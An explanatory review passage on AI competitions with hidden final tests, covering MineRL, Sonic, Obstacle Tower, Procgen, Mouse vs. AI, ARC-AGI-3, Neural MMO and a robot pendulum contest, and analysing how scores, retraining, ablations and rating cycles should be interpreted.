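The teams kept working between the rounds, so the results do not establish that cit-ec.de had a robust method and NoActionWasted a fragile one. The organisers suggest this when they write that the programs that did well in the final were the robust ones. In the first round, cit-ec.de competed in a separate track, where agents could learn only from human demonstrations. It then switched to the main track, where it could also use 8 million frames of practice. BeepBoop entered one of the organisers' baselines in the first round and its own improved version of another in the final.

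HelloWorld's result shows how much such changes matter. The team split the task into stages with a separate policy for each. Its first entry had policies for chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe and digging stone. For the final it added two more, one for making stone tools and one that searched for iron ore more or less at random. Mao and colleagues list how far the final agent got in its 200 test episodes. Without the rewards beyond stone, it would have averaged about 15 points, less than the first entry's 19.84. So the added policies account for the whole rise, and the older ones may even have done worse in the changed world. The comparison is rough because the team may have revised the older policies too, and the first entry may have earned a few later rewards by luck.

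Kanervisto and colleagues report that the original 2020 winner, with a score above 70, was "retroactively disqualified for breaking the rules". They name neither the team nor the rule, but cit-ec.de, first in the table, was the only team with such a score. Mao and colleagues leave cit-ec.de out of their table and count HelloWorld as the winner of both rounds. The organisers had trained the winning program themselves but still missed the violation at the time. Retraining shows that a program produces its score, but somebody has to read the code to check that it follows the rules.

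The average scores of the top nine teams don't settle the question of robustness. In 2019 the average fell from 31.77 in the first round to 25.84 in the final, as one would expect if the changed world made the task harder. In 2020 it rose from 8.13 to 16.42, but cit-ec.de scored almost half of the points in that final. If its score is replaced by zero, the average is 8.36, close to the first-round average.

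The 2019 drop in the average score is no easier to interpret, because the two lists contain different teams. The six teams on both lists improved on average, from 25.5 to 33.6. The overall average fell because the top three of the first round, MeatMountain, xt and shadowyzy, are missing from the final's top nine, and weaker teams took their places. Milani and colleagues don't explain why the three are missing. Those teams may have broken the rules, dropped out or had programs that failed in the changed world, and only the last would be evidence about robustness.

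The drop in first-round scores between the years, from 31.77 to 8.13, is more informative because changed textures can't explain it; they came only in the final. The obfuscation and stricter rules are the obvious explanation, and the 2020 organisers agree that their changes made the contest harder. But they also blame the pandemic for the smaller number of submissions, so it may explain part of the drop in scores.

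### Whether obfuscation stopped hand-crafting

The 2020 organisers write that obfuscation "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions and engineering features. As evidence, they point to the spread of K-means clustering, which at least four of the top nine teams used instead.

K-means sorts points into K groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. Entrants applied it to the lists of 64 numbers that encoded the human players' actions. The agent then chose among the K centres, which is far easier than picking 64 numbers freely. NoActionWasted used 150 groups and found that using fewer lost some rare but important actions. The entrant karolisram (2021) reported in *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* that agents sometimes had no action for looking up.

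Clustering needs no knowledge of Minecraft, so its popularity supports the organisers' claim. Its popularity is weaker evidence that the contest led teams to discover a general method, because the organisers had supplied this one. All their 2020 baselines used K-means, and MineRL's tutorial *K-means exploration* shows how to apply it to the obfuscated actions.

Teams also found ways to recover some of the hidden meaning. HelloWorld clustered the actions that changed the inventory numbers separately from those that didn't, since actions that leave the inventory alone are mostly movement, while the others chop, dig or craft. To make stone tools, its agent chose at random among the relevant crafting actions until it had tried them often enough. The program didn't specify which action made a furnace, but the team knew that a furnace had to come next and that repeated crafting would eventually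 produce one.

MajiManji looked for actions that people took in most episodes but only rarely, and had its agent try them occasionally. This trick is clever and general, but someone who knows about crafting tables would also think of it. The organisers acknowledge that such knowledge influenced the structure of the entries, for example in the decision to split the task into stages.

The obfuscation stopped teams from hard-coding a rule such as crafting planks after collecting three logs, but they could still use their knowledge of how the game works. As a better test, the organisers suggest training the same programs in a second domain as well. This is possible in principle because the encoding can turn any game's actions into 64 unlabelled numbers. A program built around Minecraft's chain of tools would then also have to work in a game without one.

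### What retraining costs, and whom it excludes

The 2019 organisers had committed to up to 390 machine-days of training, with 13 finalists, five programs per finalist and six days per program. Retraining all of the more than 540 first-round submissions would have taken over 3,200 machine-days. Houghton and colleagues therefore recommend retraining only finalists. Even with only finalists to retrain, the organisers fell behind schedule. Extra machines can't shorten a six-day run on a fixed machine.

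The main drawback for entrants is difficulty. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded after two contests that the restrictions limited active participation to people already highly skilled in reinforcement learning. The number of registered individuals fell from 1,115 in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021, although the number of teams doubled in 2020 before falling again. To help entrants who lacked computing power, Microsoft gave 50 people $500 of credit each in 2019, and every finalist team received $1,500. Companies faced a different obstacle from 2020, when every entry had to be open. In 2019 they could enter without revealing their code.

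In 2021 the organisers added an introductory track with the same task and almost no restrictions. Teams could write rules by hand, train for as long as they liked and submit only the finished agent. The two best teams in this track also took the top two places in the restricted track, in reverse order. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 in the introductory track and 22.97 in the restricted one, while X3 scored 442.38 and 76.97.

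WinOrGoHome's unrestricted agent obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, the first diamonds in any MineRL contest. The team had designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and added rewards of its own. It then trained the agent for 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted track's limit. Comparing the two tracks shows that ranking finished agents and ranking learning procedures can produce different winners, even with the same teams and task, although it can't show which of WinOrGoHome's advantages mattered most.

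### Diamonds since the contests

Agents kept improving under the restricted rules, but none reached the diamond. *JueWu-MC* (2021), which describes X3's winning method, compares it stage by stage with HelloWorld's 2020 agent. X3's agent collected wood, the first stage, in 92% of episodes, compared with 64% for HelloWorld's. Multiplying the success rates of the first five stages suggests that X3's agent reached iron ore in about a third of episodes, compared with 7% for HelloWorld's.

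Some later successes built on work from the contests. The *useful links* page of MineRL's documentation lists two further papers whose agents obtained a diamond, and one is a follow-up by the team that won in 2019.

By late 2026, agents based on language models obtained diamonds regularly. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write short programs, which call ready-made tools for tasks such as mining a given block. When the tools could use only information that had been in the agent's line of sight or that it had learned by acting, three mid-sized models reached the diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, and the strongest model did so in 72%. The task was easier than MineRL's because a run lasted an hour of game time instead of 15 minutes, the agent could die and start again, and it was given the exact type of every block in view.

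These agents owe little to the methods that the contests were meant to encourage. They rely on hand-written tools and on language models pretrained on a huge scale. The MineRL rules banned such hand-written behaviour but allowed publicly available pretrained models, except that in 2020 they excluded those trained on Minecraft data. The closest precedent is the 2021 team SneakySquids, which came third in the restricted track. It trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict human players' actions and found that it learned faster than a similar network starting from scratch. But that model chose the individual moves, whereas in the 2026 agents the tools choose them.

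Yi and colleagues also ran into the problem that had led the MineRL organisers to ask for training code. Standard mining tools look up blocks in the game's memory, including ore buried where the agent has never been. With that access, the mid-sized models reached the diamond in 76% to 94% of runs, and each outscored the strongest model playing without it.

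## What finals on unseen levels and games have shown

Video games suit hidden finals because organisers can make new levels, or whole new games, that no team has played. Three contests did this between 2018 and 2020, and the winners of all three used tuned or extended versions of existing algorithms. Two later contests changed what the world looked like and hid the rules of the game.

### New Sonic levels in 2018

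In 2018 OpenAI ran a contest on Sonic the Hedgehog, a game about running and jumping to the end of a level. Teams practised on existing levels and submitted learning programs, which then continued learning on levels the teams had never seen. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reports that 923 teams registered and 229 made submissions, with 4,448 evaluations in total, or about 20 per submitting team.

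The leaderboard used five levels that OpenAI had made with a level editor and described as low-quality. Teams received a score and a video for each submission, so they could easily overfit to these levels. For the final, OpenAI took the latest submission from each of the top ten teams and ran it on 11 new levels by skilled designers, three times per level with different seeds. The ranking changed only a little, so the repeated submissions evidently hadn't distorted the order at the top. Dharmaraja, the team that had led the leaderboard, won. OpenAI plotted the leaderboard scores without listing them, so it is unclear how much scores fell, if at all. A fall would be hard to interpret anyway, because the professional levels may have been harder.

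Dharmaraja won with a score of 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000, while OpenAI's best baseline scored 4,070. The baseline used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy while limiting how much each step can change it. It trained one network on all the practice levels and then continued training on the test level. Dharmaraja kept this method and added colour images, some common button combinations and a reward for reaching screens that looked new. The third-placed entrant, aborg, used the same method with extra practice levels from other Sonic games and a better learning rate.

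The team called mistake came second with 4,446 points. It used Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, and started from scratch on every test level. With a few changed settings and one extra network layer, it scored 948 points more than OpenAI's Rainbow baseline. When OpenAI gave PPO and Rainbow the same joint practice, their scores differed by only 227 points. The changes to Rainbow therefore made about four times as much difference as switching between PPO and Rainbow. Joint practice raised the score of OpenAI's Rainbow by 345 points, but mistake found that joint practice made its own version worse.

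OpenAI was surprised that some of the top entries were just tuned baselines. It also concluded that the winners had used general methods "rather than competition-specific hacks", and took this as a sign that nobody could cheat on this problem. The new levels in the final support that conclusion for tricks tied to the leaderboard. But button combinations and extra Sonic levels rely on knowledge of Sonic, and the final couldn't show how much they would help in another game.

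### The Obstacle Tower

Unity, which makes software for building games, held its contest in 2019. The agent had to climb a tower whose floors contained locked doors, keys and puzzles, and each seed generated a different tower. Teams trained on 100 towers, and the final used five others. More than 350 teams entered the first round, and the 44 that Unity lists as qualifiers had averaged at least five floors on unseen towers. Unity then enlarged the tower from 25 floors to 100, adding enemies and new visual styles.

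Unity's own agents had averaged a little over three floors. People with no video game experience averaged 15 and often reached 20. Six entries in the final reached at least ten, according to Unity.

| Entrant | Main algorithm | First round (floors) | Final (floors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Nichol | PPO with human demonstrations | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Compscience.org | PPO | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Songbin Choi | PPO with human demonstrations | 5.6 | 13.2 |
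| Joe Booth | PPO with human demonstrations | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Doug Meng | IMPALA | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| UEFDL | A2C | 5.0 | 10.0 |

All six scores rose, although the tower now had more floors. The entrants had kept improving their agents, and the new floors began at the 25th, which was above even the winner's average. Unity had also made the puzzle rooms a little easier by moving a reset button that agents tended to press by accident.

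The scores cluster at the floors where a new skill becomes necessary. Of the 44 qualifiers, 33 averaged between 5.0 and 5.6 floors. UEFDL trained a separate model for floors 5 to 9, where the agent had to find keys. Its models for higher floors never learned to solve the puzzle there. So an agent that learns one new skill can gain several floors at once, and the gap between 10 and 13 floors may be due to a single puzzle.

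Nichol first recorded human play and trained a network to imitate it. He then improved this network with a modified PPO. Standard PPO often maximises J(π) + βH(π), where J(π) is the expected reward, H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are and β sets how much the randomness counts. The bonus keeps the agent exploring. Nichol replaced it, so that his agent maximised

J(π) − βD(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the policy that imitates people and D measures how far the agent has moved away from it. An agent trained this way explores by doing roughly what a person might do, which is far more likely to solve a puzzle than random button presses.

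The final tested agents on new towers with familiar visual themes. Unity had also built a harder test with a theme that never appeared in training, but Unity's baselines performed "catastrophically" on it, so the company left it out of the contest. The scores therefore show that agents could cope with new layouts, but not whether they could cope with new themes. Even with familiar themes, Choi suspected that his agent had overfitted, because he had trained it on all 100 towers and held none out for validation.

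### Procgen and the cost of having few levels

The 2020 Procgen contest had one track for sample efficiency, with unlimited training levels, and another for generalisation, with only 200 training levels per game. According to AIcrowd, the organisers chose 200 because it left a gap between training and test scores that was neither too large nor too small. They retrained each finalist's program on 20 games, for up to 8 million steps and two hours per game on one graphics processor, then tested the agents in both tracks on 1,000 random levels of each game.

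Teams could never play the four hidden games, but one of them counted for half the score in the first round, and all four together counted for half on the second-round leaderboard. Teams therefore had weeks of feedback on these games before the final, which used the same four.

Mohanty and colleagues rescaled each game's reward to roughly 0 to 1, using (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), and averaged over the games. The table shows seven of the ten finalists and the baseline. The last column is the score with 200 levels divided by the score with unlimited levels.

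| Team | Main algorithm | Unlimited levels | 200 levels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.768 | 0.608 | 79% |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.670 | 0.529 | 79% |
| Alpha | not stated | 0.707 | 0.519 | 73% |
| ttom | PPO | 0.639 | 0.494 | 77% |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.723 | 0.490 | 68% |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.734 | 0.445 | 61% |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.692 | 0.369 | 53% |
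| Baseline | PPO | 0.370 | 0.200 | 54% |

Across all ten finalists, the average fell from 0.685 to 0.477, a drop of about 30%. This is a cleaner measure than the fall from a leaderboard to a final because the test levels came from the same distribution in both tracks, but it is still imperfect because teams could submit a different program to each track.

TRI, from the Toyota Research Institute, won both tracks with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG). PPG extends PPO by partly separating choosing actions from predicting future reward, which allows it to reuse more of its data. TRI scored highest on new levels, but it kept the same share of its performance there as MSRL, a Microsoft team that used ordinary PPO. TRI learned better in general, and there is no sign that training on few levels hurt it less than it hurt MSRL.

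The order of the other teams changed a great deal between the tracks. Joao Schapke was second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL went from seventh to second. The rank correlation over the ten finalists is about 0.3, so a team's rank in one track was a weak predictor of its rank in the other. The organisers mistakenly credit PPG with the top two places in generalisation, but their table has MSRL's PPO in second place and Gamma's PPG in fifth.

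### Fog and changed light

The Mouse vs. AI contest of 2025 tested how well agents coped with changes in the appearance of their environment. The agent had to find a sphere in a natural-looking landscape, using a small greyscale image about as sharp as a mouse's vision. The organisers had recorded mice doing the same task. Half of the score was the success rate under normal conditions, and half was the success rate under fog, changed lighting and other visual disturbances held back for the test.

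*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used PPO with a network of two image-processing layers and scored 95.4%. Its success rate fell only from 96.8% to 94.0% when the organisers disturbed the images. A version with a four-layer network fell from 91.4% to 84%, and one with 24 layers fell from 81% to 51%.

The team's figures don't fully support its conclusion that small networks are more robust because they can't memorise the training images. A network that had memorised those images should do well under normal conditions, but the 24-layer network was already the worst of the three there. The team also reports that deep networks varied a lot between training runs and sometimes failed to learn at all, so the large network may simply have trained badly. The same doubt applies to the experiment in which the team added artificial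 rain, fog and darkness to training, because the four-layer network then scored lower under normal conditions as well as under disturbance.

The paper reports how six designs scored under disturbance. If the team had these scores during the contest, it could have chosen the design that coped best with the hidden disturbances without seeing them.

A second track scored each agent's network on how well it predicted the activity of more than 19,000 neurons in the mice's visual cortex. The same team won with a much deeper network, which scored 0.152, compared with 0.145 for its small one. However, copies of the deep network saved at different points in training scored between 0.147 and 0.152, so the choice of when to stop training mattered almost as much as the choice of network.

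### ARC-AGI-3 from 2025 to December 2026

In ARC-AGI-3 the organisers hide whole games, including the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score for a completed level as (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 1, where a is the agent's number of actions and h is a human baseline. This baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15.

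An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%. One that plays the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores 40%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent wins every game but explores too much. The foundation tested each game on ten people and required at least two of them to finish it, so every game is solvable, but an average person would not necessarily reach the human level of 100%.

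A preview contest in the summer of 2025 ranked agents by the number of levels they completed on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from the company Tufa Labs, completed 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Each game had eight to ten levels, so this was well over half. Its efficiency score was only 12.58% because it used so many moves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes StochasticGoose as reinforcement learning with an image-processing network. It also reports that more than 1,200 people had played the preview games, most of them successfully.

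When the full version opened in March 2026, the best general-purpose language models scored below 1% on hidden games. Entrants in that year's contest were limited to one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Their scores still varied widely. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on hidden games, while Tufa Labs won the final again with 72.56% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

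The leading methods had changed completely within a year. In June 2026, ARC Prize gave its first interim prize to a Tufa Labs entry in which a small language model writes and runs Python code to work out each game. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model and that better base models helped. The third-placed entrant had built a framework that generated several possible moves and picked the best, but its highest score came from a version with these steps switched off. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a later system whose agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and credits its high rank to many small choices in design, training and software.

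Frieder's best version reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard, three points above the winning score in the final. If that version competed in the final, it must have scored at least three points lower. The drop from public games to hidden ones can be much larger. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on a hidden set, a drop of about two fifths. The foundation made the hidden games harder on purpose, so any player's score would have dropped somewhat.

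With Zeng and colleagues' own harness, the program around the model, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The reruns used either Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher effort setting. The team couldn't try the hidden games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on the same harness, notes that the foundation does not release them for general academic use. The third-placed entrant in June had warned that checks on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

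By September 2026, models no longer always scored low on hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on a hidden set with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The same model at the same effort setting scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. OpenAI had found a similar gain in July, which its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes to keeping earlier reasoning and compressing long histories.

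Which model looks best can also depend on the harness. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With harnesses adapted to each provider, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. Most of Gemini's shortfall on the standard harness came from losing its reasoning between moves, but a reader who saw only those results could easily have concluded that it was bad at learning unfamiliar games.

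### From the winning team to the winning method

Teams that used the same algorithm often finished far apart, so these results shouldn't be read as a ranking of methods, with PPG as the robust algorithm of 2020 and small networks as the robust choice of 2025. In Procgen, the two PPG teams differed by 0.118 in generalisation, while the best PPG team beat the best PPO team by only 0.079. In the Obstacle Tower, Nichol won with a form of PPO, but when Meng tried PPO, he couldn't consistently get it past floor seven. Meng suspected that the type of algorithm caused his failures with PPO and Rainbow, but Nichol's result shows that PPO itself wasn't the obstacle.

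Tufa Labs is the opposite case, in which the team stayed the same and the method changed. It won the 2025 preview with a small network trained by reinforcement learning and led in June 2026 with a language model that wrote code. The team's skill and persistence are a likelier explanation for both results than the algorithm, though two results are limited evidence.

Teams also differ in computing power. Compscience.org trained its Obstacle Tower agent for 10 billion steps. Meng's agent took about 12 days to train, and he spent most of his time trying to shorten this so that he could test more ideas. The time limits in Procgen and MineRL didn't cover the search for good settings beforehand. MSRL ran automated searches over all of PPO's settings on Microsoft's cloud service. An entrant with one graphics card might never have found those settings, even using the same algorithm.

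Popular methods also win more often because more teams use them. If eight of ten equally good teams use PPO and the choice of algorithm makes no difference, a PPO team will win 80% of the time. Organisers encourage this by handing out PPO code, as they did for the Retro Contest and Procgen, and Unity's toolkit also included PPO. With a deadline, it makes sense for teams to start from working code. The many wins by tuned versions of known algorithms therefore show that tuning is effective within a few months, but they are weak evidence that new algorithms would do worse given the same effort.

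A method looks more convincing when several teams succeed with it independently. Three of the top four entrants in the Obstacle Tower contest used human demonstrations, and Compscience.org used a similar technique to steer its agent on the early floors. These results are better evidence than Nichol's win alone, because four separate teams are unlikely to have had the same lucky settings. But keen entrants may have been both more willing to record hours of play and better at everything else.

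### What an ablation adds

An ablation removes one part of an agent and keeps the rest the same, to see how much that part contributed. Because the same team builds both versions, differences in skill between teams have little effect on the comparison. Few contest entries come with a thorough ablation. Compscience.org, for example, ran out of time in the Obstacle Tower contest before it could work out what each of its techniques had contributed.

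Pham and colleagues did publish an ablation for Mouse vs. AI. They had added two parts to their small network. One was normalisation, which rescales each image by its recent average and spread, so that a darker scene looks much like a normal one. The other was a gating layer, which can turn down features that have become unreliable. Two parts give four combinations, with these overall scores:

| | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
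|---|---|---|
| Without gating | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| With gating | 91.8% | 95.4% |

Pham and colleagues say that the effects of normalisation and gating are roughly additive, and they credit normalisation with 3.8 points. Their table doesn't fit this. If the table is right, normalisation alone added nothing, gating alone added 0.2 points, and the two together added 3.8, which would mean that each needs the other. More likely, the top right-hand figure, for normalisation alone, is a mistake, because the scores behind it are identical to those of the version with neither part. In that case, the effect of normalisation alone is unknown. The gated version also trained for an extra 350,000 steps, so even the 0.2 points may have come from longer training.

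The computing time needed to test every combination of changes grows quickly. TRI's Procgen entry differed from the baseline in at least six ways: the algorithm, altered images in training, rescaled rewards, a penalty for doing nothing, a wider network, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Six changes give 64 combinations. With three two-hour runs on each of 20 games, testing one combination takes up to 120 hours on a graphics processor, and testing all 64 takes up to 7,680. Removing one change at a time requires only seven versions and up to 840 hours, but it can miss cases in which two changes work only together.

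MSRL's entry serves almost as an ablation, although it was not intended as one. The team kept basic PPO and changed only its settings, the size of its network and a standard penalty on large network weights. Its generalisation score was 0.529, compared with 0.200 for the organisers' PPO baseline and 0.608 for TRI, the winner. MSRL therefore closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and TRI without a new algorithm. The remaining 20% could come from PPG, from TRI's other changes or from better tuning.

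MSRL also found that altering the training images didn't help, whereas TRI and Gamma reported that it did. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since Mohanty and colleagues note that the benefit sometimes became insignificant once a team had tuned its network and algorithm well. This dependence on tuning is a general weakness of ablations. A team tunes its settings for the complete agent, so if it removes one part without retuning, the rest may do badly only because the settings no longer fit. A fair test of PPG against PPO would require tuning both with equal effort, but the Procgen finalists had no reason to spend two hours per game tuning an algorithm they weren't going to enter.

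## Finals against other entrants and on real machines

The Procgen organisers controlled the test conditions in their final because a program generated the levels. Organisers have less control when agents play against other teams' agents, since each team can change its strategy until the deadline, or when agents run on a physical robot, since no simulator reproduces its friction and delays exactly. This makes such finals more realistic but their scores harder to interpret.

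### How ratings work, and what cycles do to them

In a game between entrants, an agent's score also depends on its opponents. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, the organisers' paper on a 2022 contest in the game world Neural MMO, gives an example. One agent might score well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones, while another scores above average against everyone. Their mean scores may be close, even though the second is clearly more robust.

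Rating systems correct for the strength of the opponents. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player i a number rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points above its opponent wins 76% of matches, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%. A player's rating is the value at which the predicted number of wins equals the actual number, so a player that wins half its matches against strong opponents gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak opponents. The Neural MMO organisers used TrueSkill, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and can handle matches between many teams.

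Both systems rate all the agents on a single scale, which works badly when the results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 90% of their matches. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its matches and all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict an even match between any two of them, although one of the two wins 90% of the time.

When entrants play each other, an agent's ranking depends on who else enters. The table shows each agent's share of wins when all entrants play each other equally often and identical agents split their matches evenly.

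| Field | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One A, three Bs, one C | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| One A, one B, three Cs | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Agent A comes first against one set of entrants and last against another, even though the agent hasn't changed. Running more matches doesn't help, because it only measures the same win percentages more precisely. Copeland's method, an election rule based on head-to-head records, leaves the original three agents tied because they beat one another in a cycle. Readers can see this cycle only if the organisers publish the results for every pair.

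Entries in Neural MMO could plausibly beat one another in a cycle. According to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, the game's close-range, long-range and magical attacks relate to one another like rock, paper and scissors. In the 2022 version, up to 16 entries also share a map, so whether one entry beats another can depend on what up to 14 others do.

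### Neural MMO in 2022

In each match of the 2022 contest, 16 teams of eight agents searched a computer-generated map for food, water and equipment, and could fight one another. A team earned up to 21 points for each of four tasks: exploring, foraging, obtaining equipment and defeating opponents. The team with the most points after 1,024 steps won.

Entrants could test themselves against fixed opponents in three stages, each with ten matches against 15 teams run by the organisers. The opponents were hand-written programs in the first stage, agents trained with PPO to act individually in the second, and a network that controlled all eight members of a team in the third. The contest received 1,679 submissions, and 48 teams passed the first qualifier. Twenty teams won at least some games against the second-stage opponents, and seven did so against the third-stage ones.

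An entry can win some games without being better than the baseline. If 16 teams are equally good, each has a 1 in 16 chance of winning a match, so an entry that only equalled the baseline would have a 48% chance of winning at least one of ten matches. Teams could also submit again. The organisers' judgement that six teams were convincingly better than their best baseline is more informative.

The entries also met one another in weekly tournaments, and each played about 1,000 matches in the final one. Some teams that had ranked high in the first or second stage couldn't keep their lead against other entrants, which the organisers attribute to overfitting. The third stage was a better guide, since its top scores were similar to those in the final tournament. Strong fixed opponents can therefore partly replace matches between entrants. They are also much more convenient, because entrants had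 their results within ten minutes instead of waiting for the weekly tournament.

Both hand-written programs and learned policies did well. The hand-written programs were quicker to get working, but the learned policies overtook them, and did so sooner in the later stages, where the opponents were stronger. Teams with nearly the same score often played very differently. Of four teams that averaged about 69 points out of 84, one relied mainly on defeating opponents, while another did best at foraging and collecting equipment. This variety makes cycles more likely but doesn't prove that any occurred.

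### New tasks, maps and opponents in 2023

In the 2023 contest, whose results appeared in 2025, the organisers held back tasks and maps as well as opponents. Each agent received its own task at the start of an episode, such as reaching a certain place or acquiring a certain item. A language model converted the code that defined the task into a list of numbers. The policy received this list as input, so it could attempt tasks it had never practised.

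Entrants had 1,297 training tasks, and the organisers tested agents on 63 harder ones. The two sets overlapped by 22.3% in their kinds of condition, but by only 2.1% in their exact conditions. Training was limited to the equivalent of eight hours on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

In the preliminary evaluation, one policy controlled all 128 agents. In the final, nine policies shared the world and controlled 14 agents each, on 256 new maps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

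| Entry | Alone | With other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09 | 25.21 |
| Yao Feng | 16.56 | 24.88 |
| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 |
| Mori | 8.84 | 10.61 |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14 | 10.07 |
| Baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 |

Takeru's policy completed far more tasks in the final than in the preliminary evaluation, although nobody had improved it. The organisers explain that strong opponents get in an agent's way, and in the preliminary evaluation each of Takeru's agents had 127 equally strong rivals. The change of maps may also have contributed. The organisers' headline result is that the winner scored four times as much as the baseline, but the ratio was less than three when each policy played without other entrants. The five teams ranked in the same order both times, so in this contest the choice of opponents affected the gaps between scores but not the ranking.

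Both leading teams kept PPO and mostly repaired or adjusted what the organisers had supplied. They raised the number of training maps from 128 to more than 1,000 and removed unhelpful actions, such as giving items away. They also switched off a training aid that reduced the harm from hunger and thirst, because it would be absent from the final. Takeru rescaled the inputs, while Yao Feng added memory and new rewards. Takeru found the baseline's exploration bonus useful across many tasks, but Yao Feng dropped it.

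Mori came fourth despite mistakenly rewarding agents for dying instead of penalising them. The organisers retrained the top five programs from scratch, and four matched their original ranks. Mori's fell somewhat short, which the organisers attribute to unstable results between seeds. After a dispute over first place and further evaluation, they declared Takeru and Yao Feng joint winners.

### Coding agents against archived programs

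The entrants in a live competition change from year to year, which makes wins in different years hard to compare. Testing against archived entries avoids this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, used 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people had written for them. The games include mazes, tower defence and battles between armies.

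Seven language models worked as coding agents, each writing, testing and revising a game-playing program. The models' weights didn't change, so all the improvement was in the program. Each agent received the rules and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It could test its program against 128 opponents of its choice, with detailed replays, and 16 times against the whole archive. Yang and colleagues ran every setting three times, kept the best-rated version from each run and reported the median.

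Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the 12 games. GPT6-sol and GLM-5.3 each did so in four. No model came first in the other six, where the best finishes ranged from second to 15th. Opus 5.5 ran in different software from the other models, so the software may explain part of its lead.

An AI-written program came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Yang and colleagues connect this with the difficulty of turning complex rules into a good strategy. However, the games with long rules also had more rival programs in the archive (170 to 323 each, compared with 44 to 141 for the others), which could explain some of the difference.

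More practice didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's budget on four games where it had done poorly, it improved on two, made no progress on the others and reached first place in none. They also compared practice opponents in three games. Practising against only the four best programs gave the worst result in all three, perhaps because an agent learns little from matches it has no chance of winning.

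The archive is useful for comparison because its programs and their ratings stay fixed, so a model released next year can be tested against the same opponents. But first place doesn't mean that a program beat the best human entry. Every evaluation covers the whole archive, and the rating depends on total wins, not on which opponents the program beat, so a program could lose to the best human entry every time and still rank above it by doing better against the others.

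Archived programs also can't respond to a new strategy the way the original contestants could. The coding agents got up to 16 results against the same opponents that decided their rank. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' scores don't measure how well the programs would do against unseen opponents. The study shows that current models can use repeated feedback to develop programs that win against a fixed field, which is easier than winning a contest with a secret final.

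### The same controllers in simulation and on a robot

The AI Olympics with RealAIGym, run by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and partners, tests controllers on a real machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, held at a robotics conference in Abu Dhabi in 2024. The robot was a pendulum with two links, 20 and 30 centimetres long, and a motor at each joint. A controller had ten seconds to swing it up from hanging and balance it upright.

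The contest had two tracks. In the acrobot track only the elbow motor drove the movement, and in the pendubot track only the shoulder motor did. The other motor could supply a small torque to offset friction.

At the AI Olympics at IROS 2024, teams first competed in simulation, and the best four went on to the real robot. According to DFKI's *aiolympics at iros 2024* (2024), each team had 15 hours of remote access, including two for a final test. The teams could then make adjustments at the conference before the ten trials that decided the result. During each trial, the organisers applied random bursts of torque to both motors at times the teams didn't know in advance.

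The performance score was

S = c · (1 − ⅕ Σ tanh(wᵢcᵢ)),

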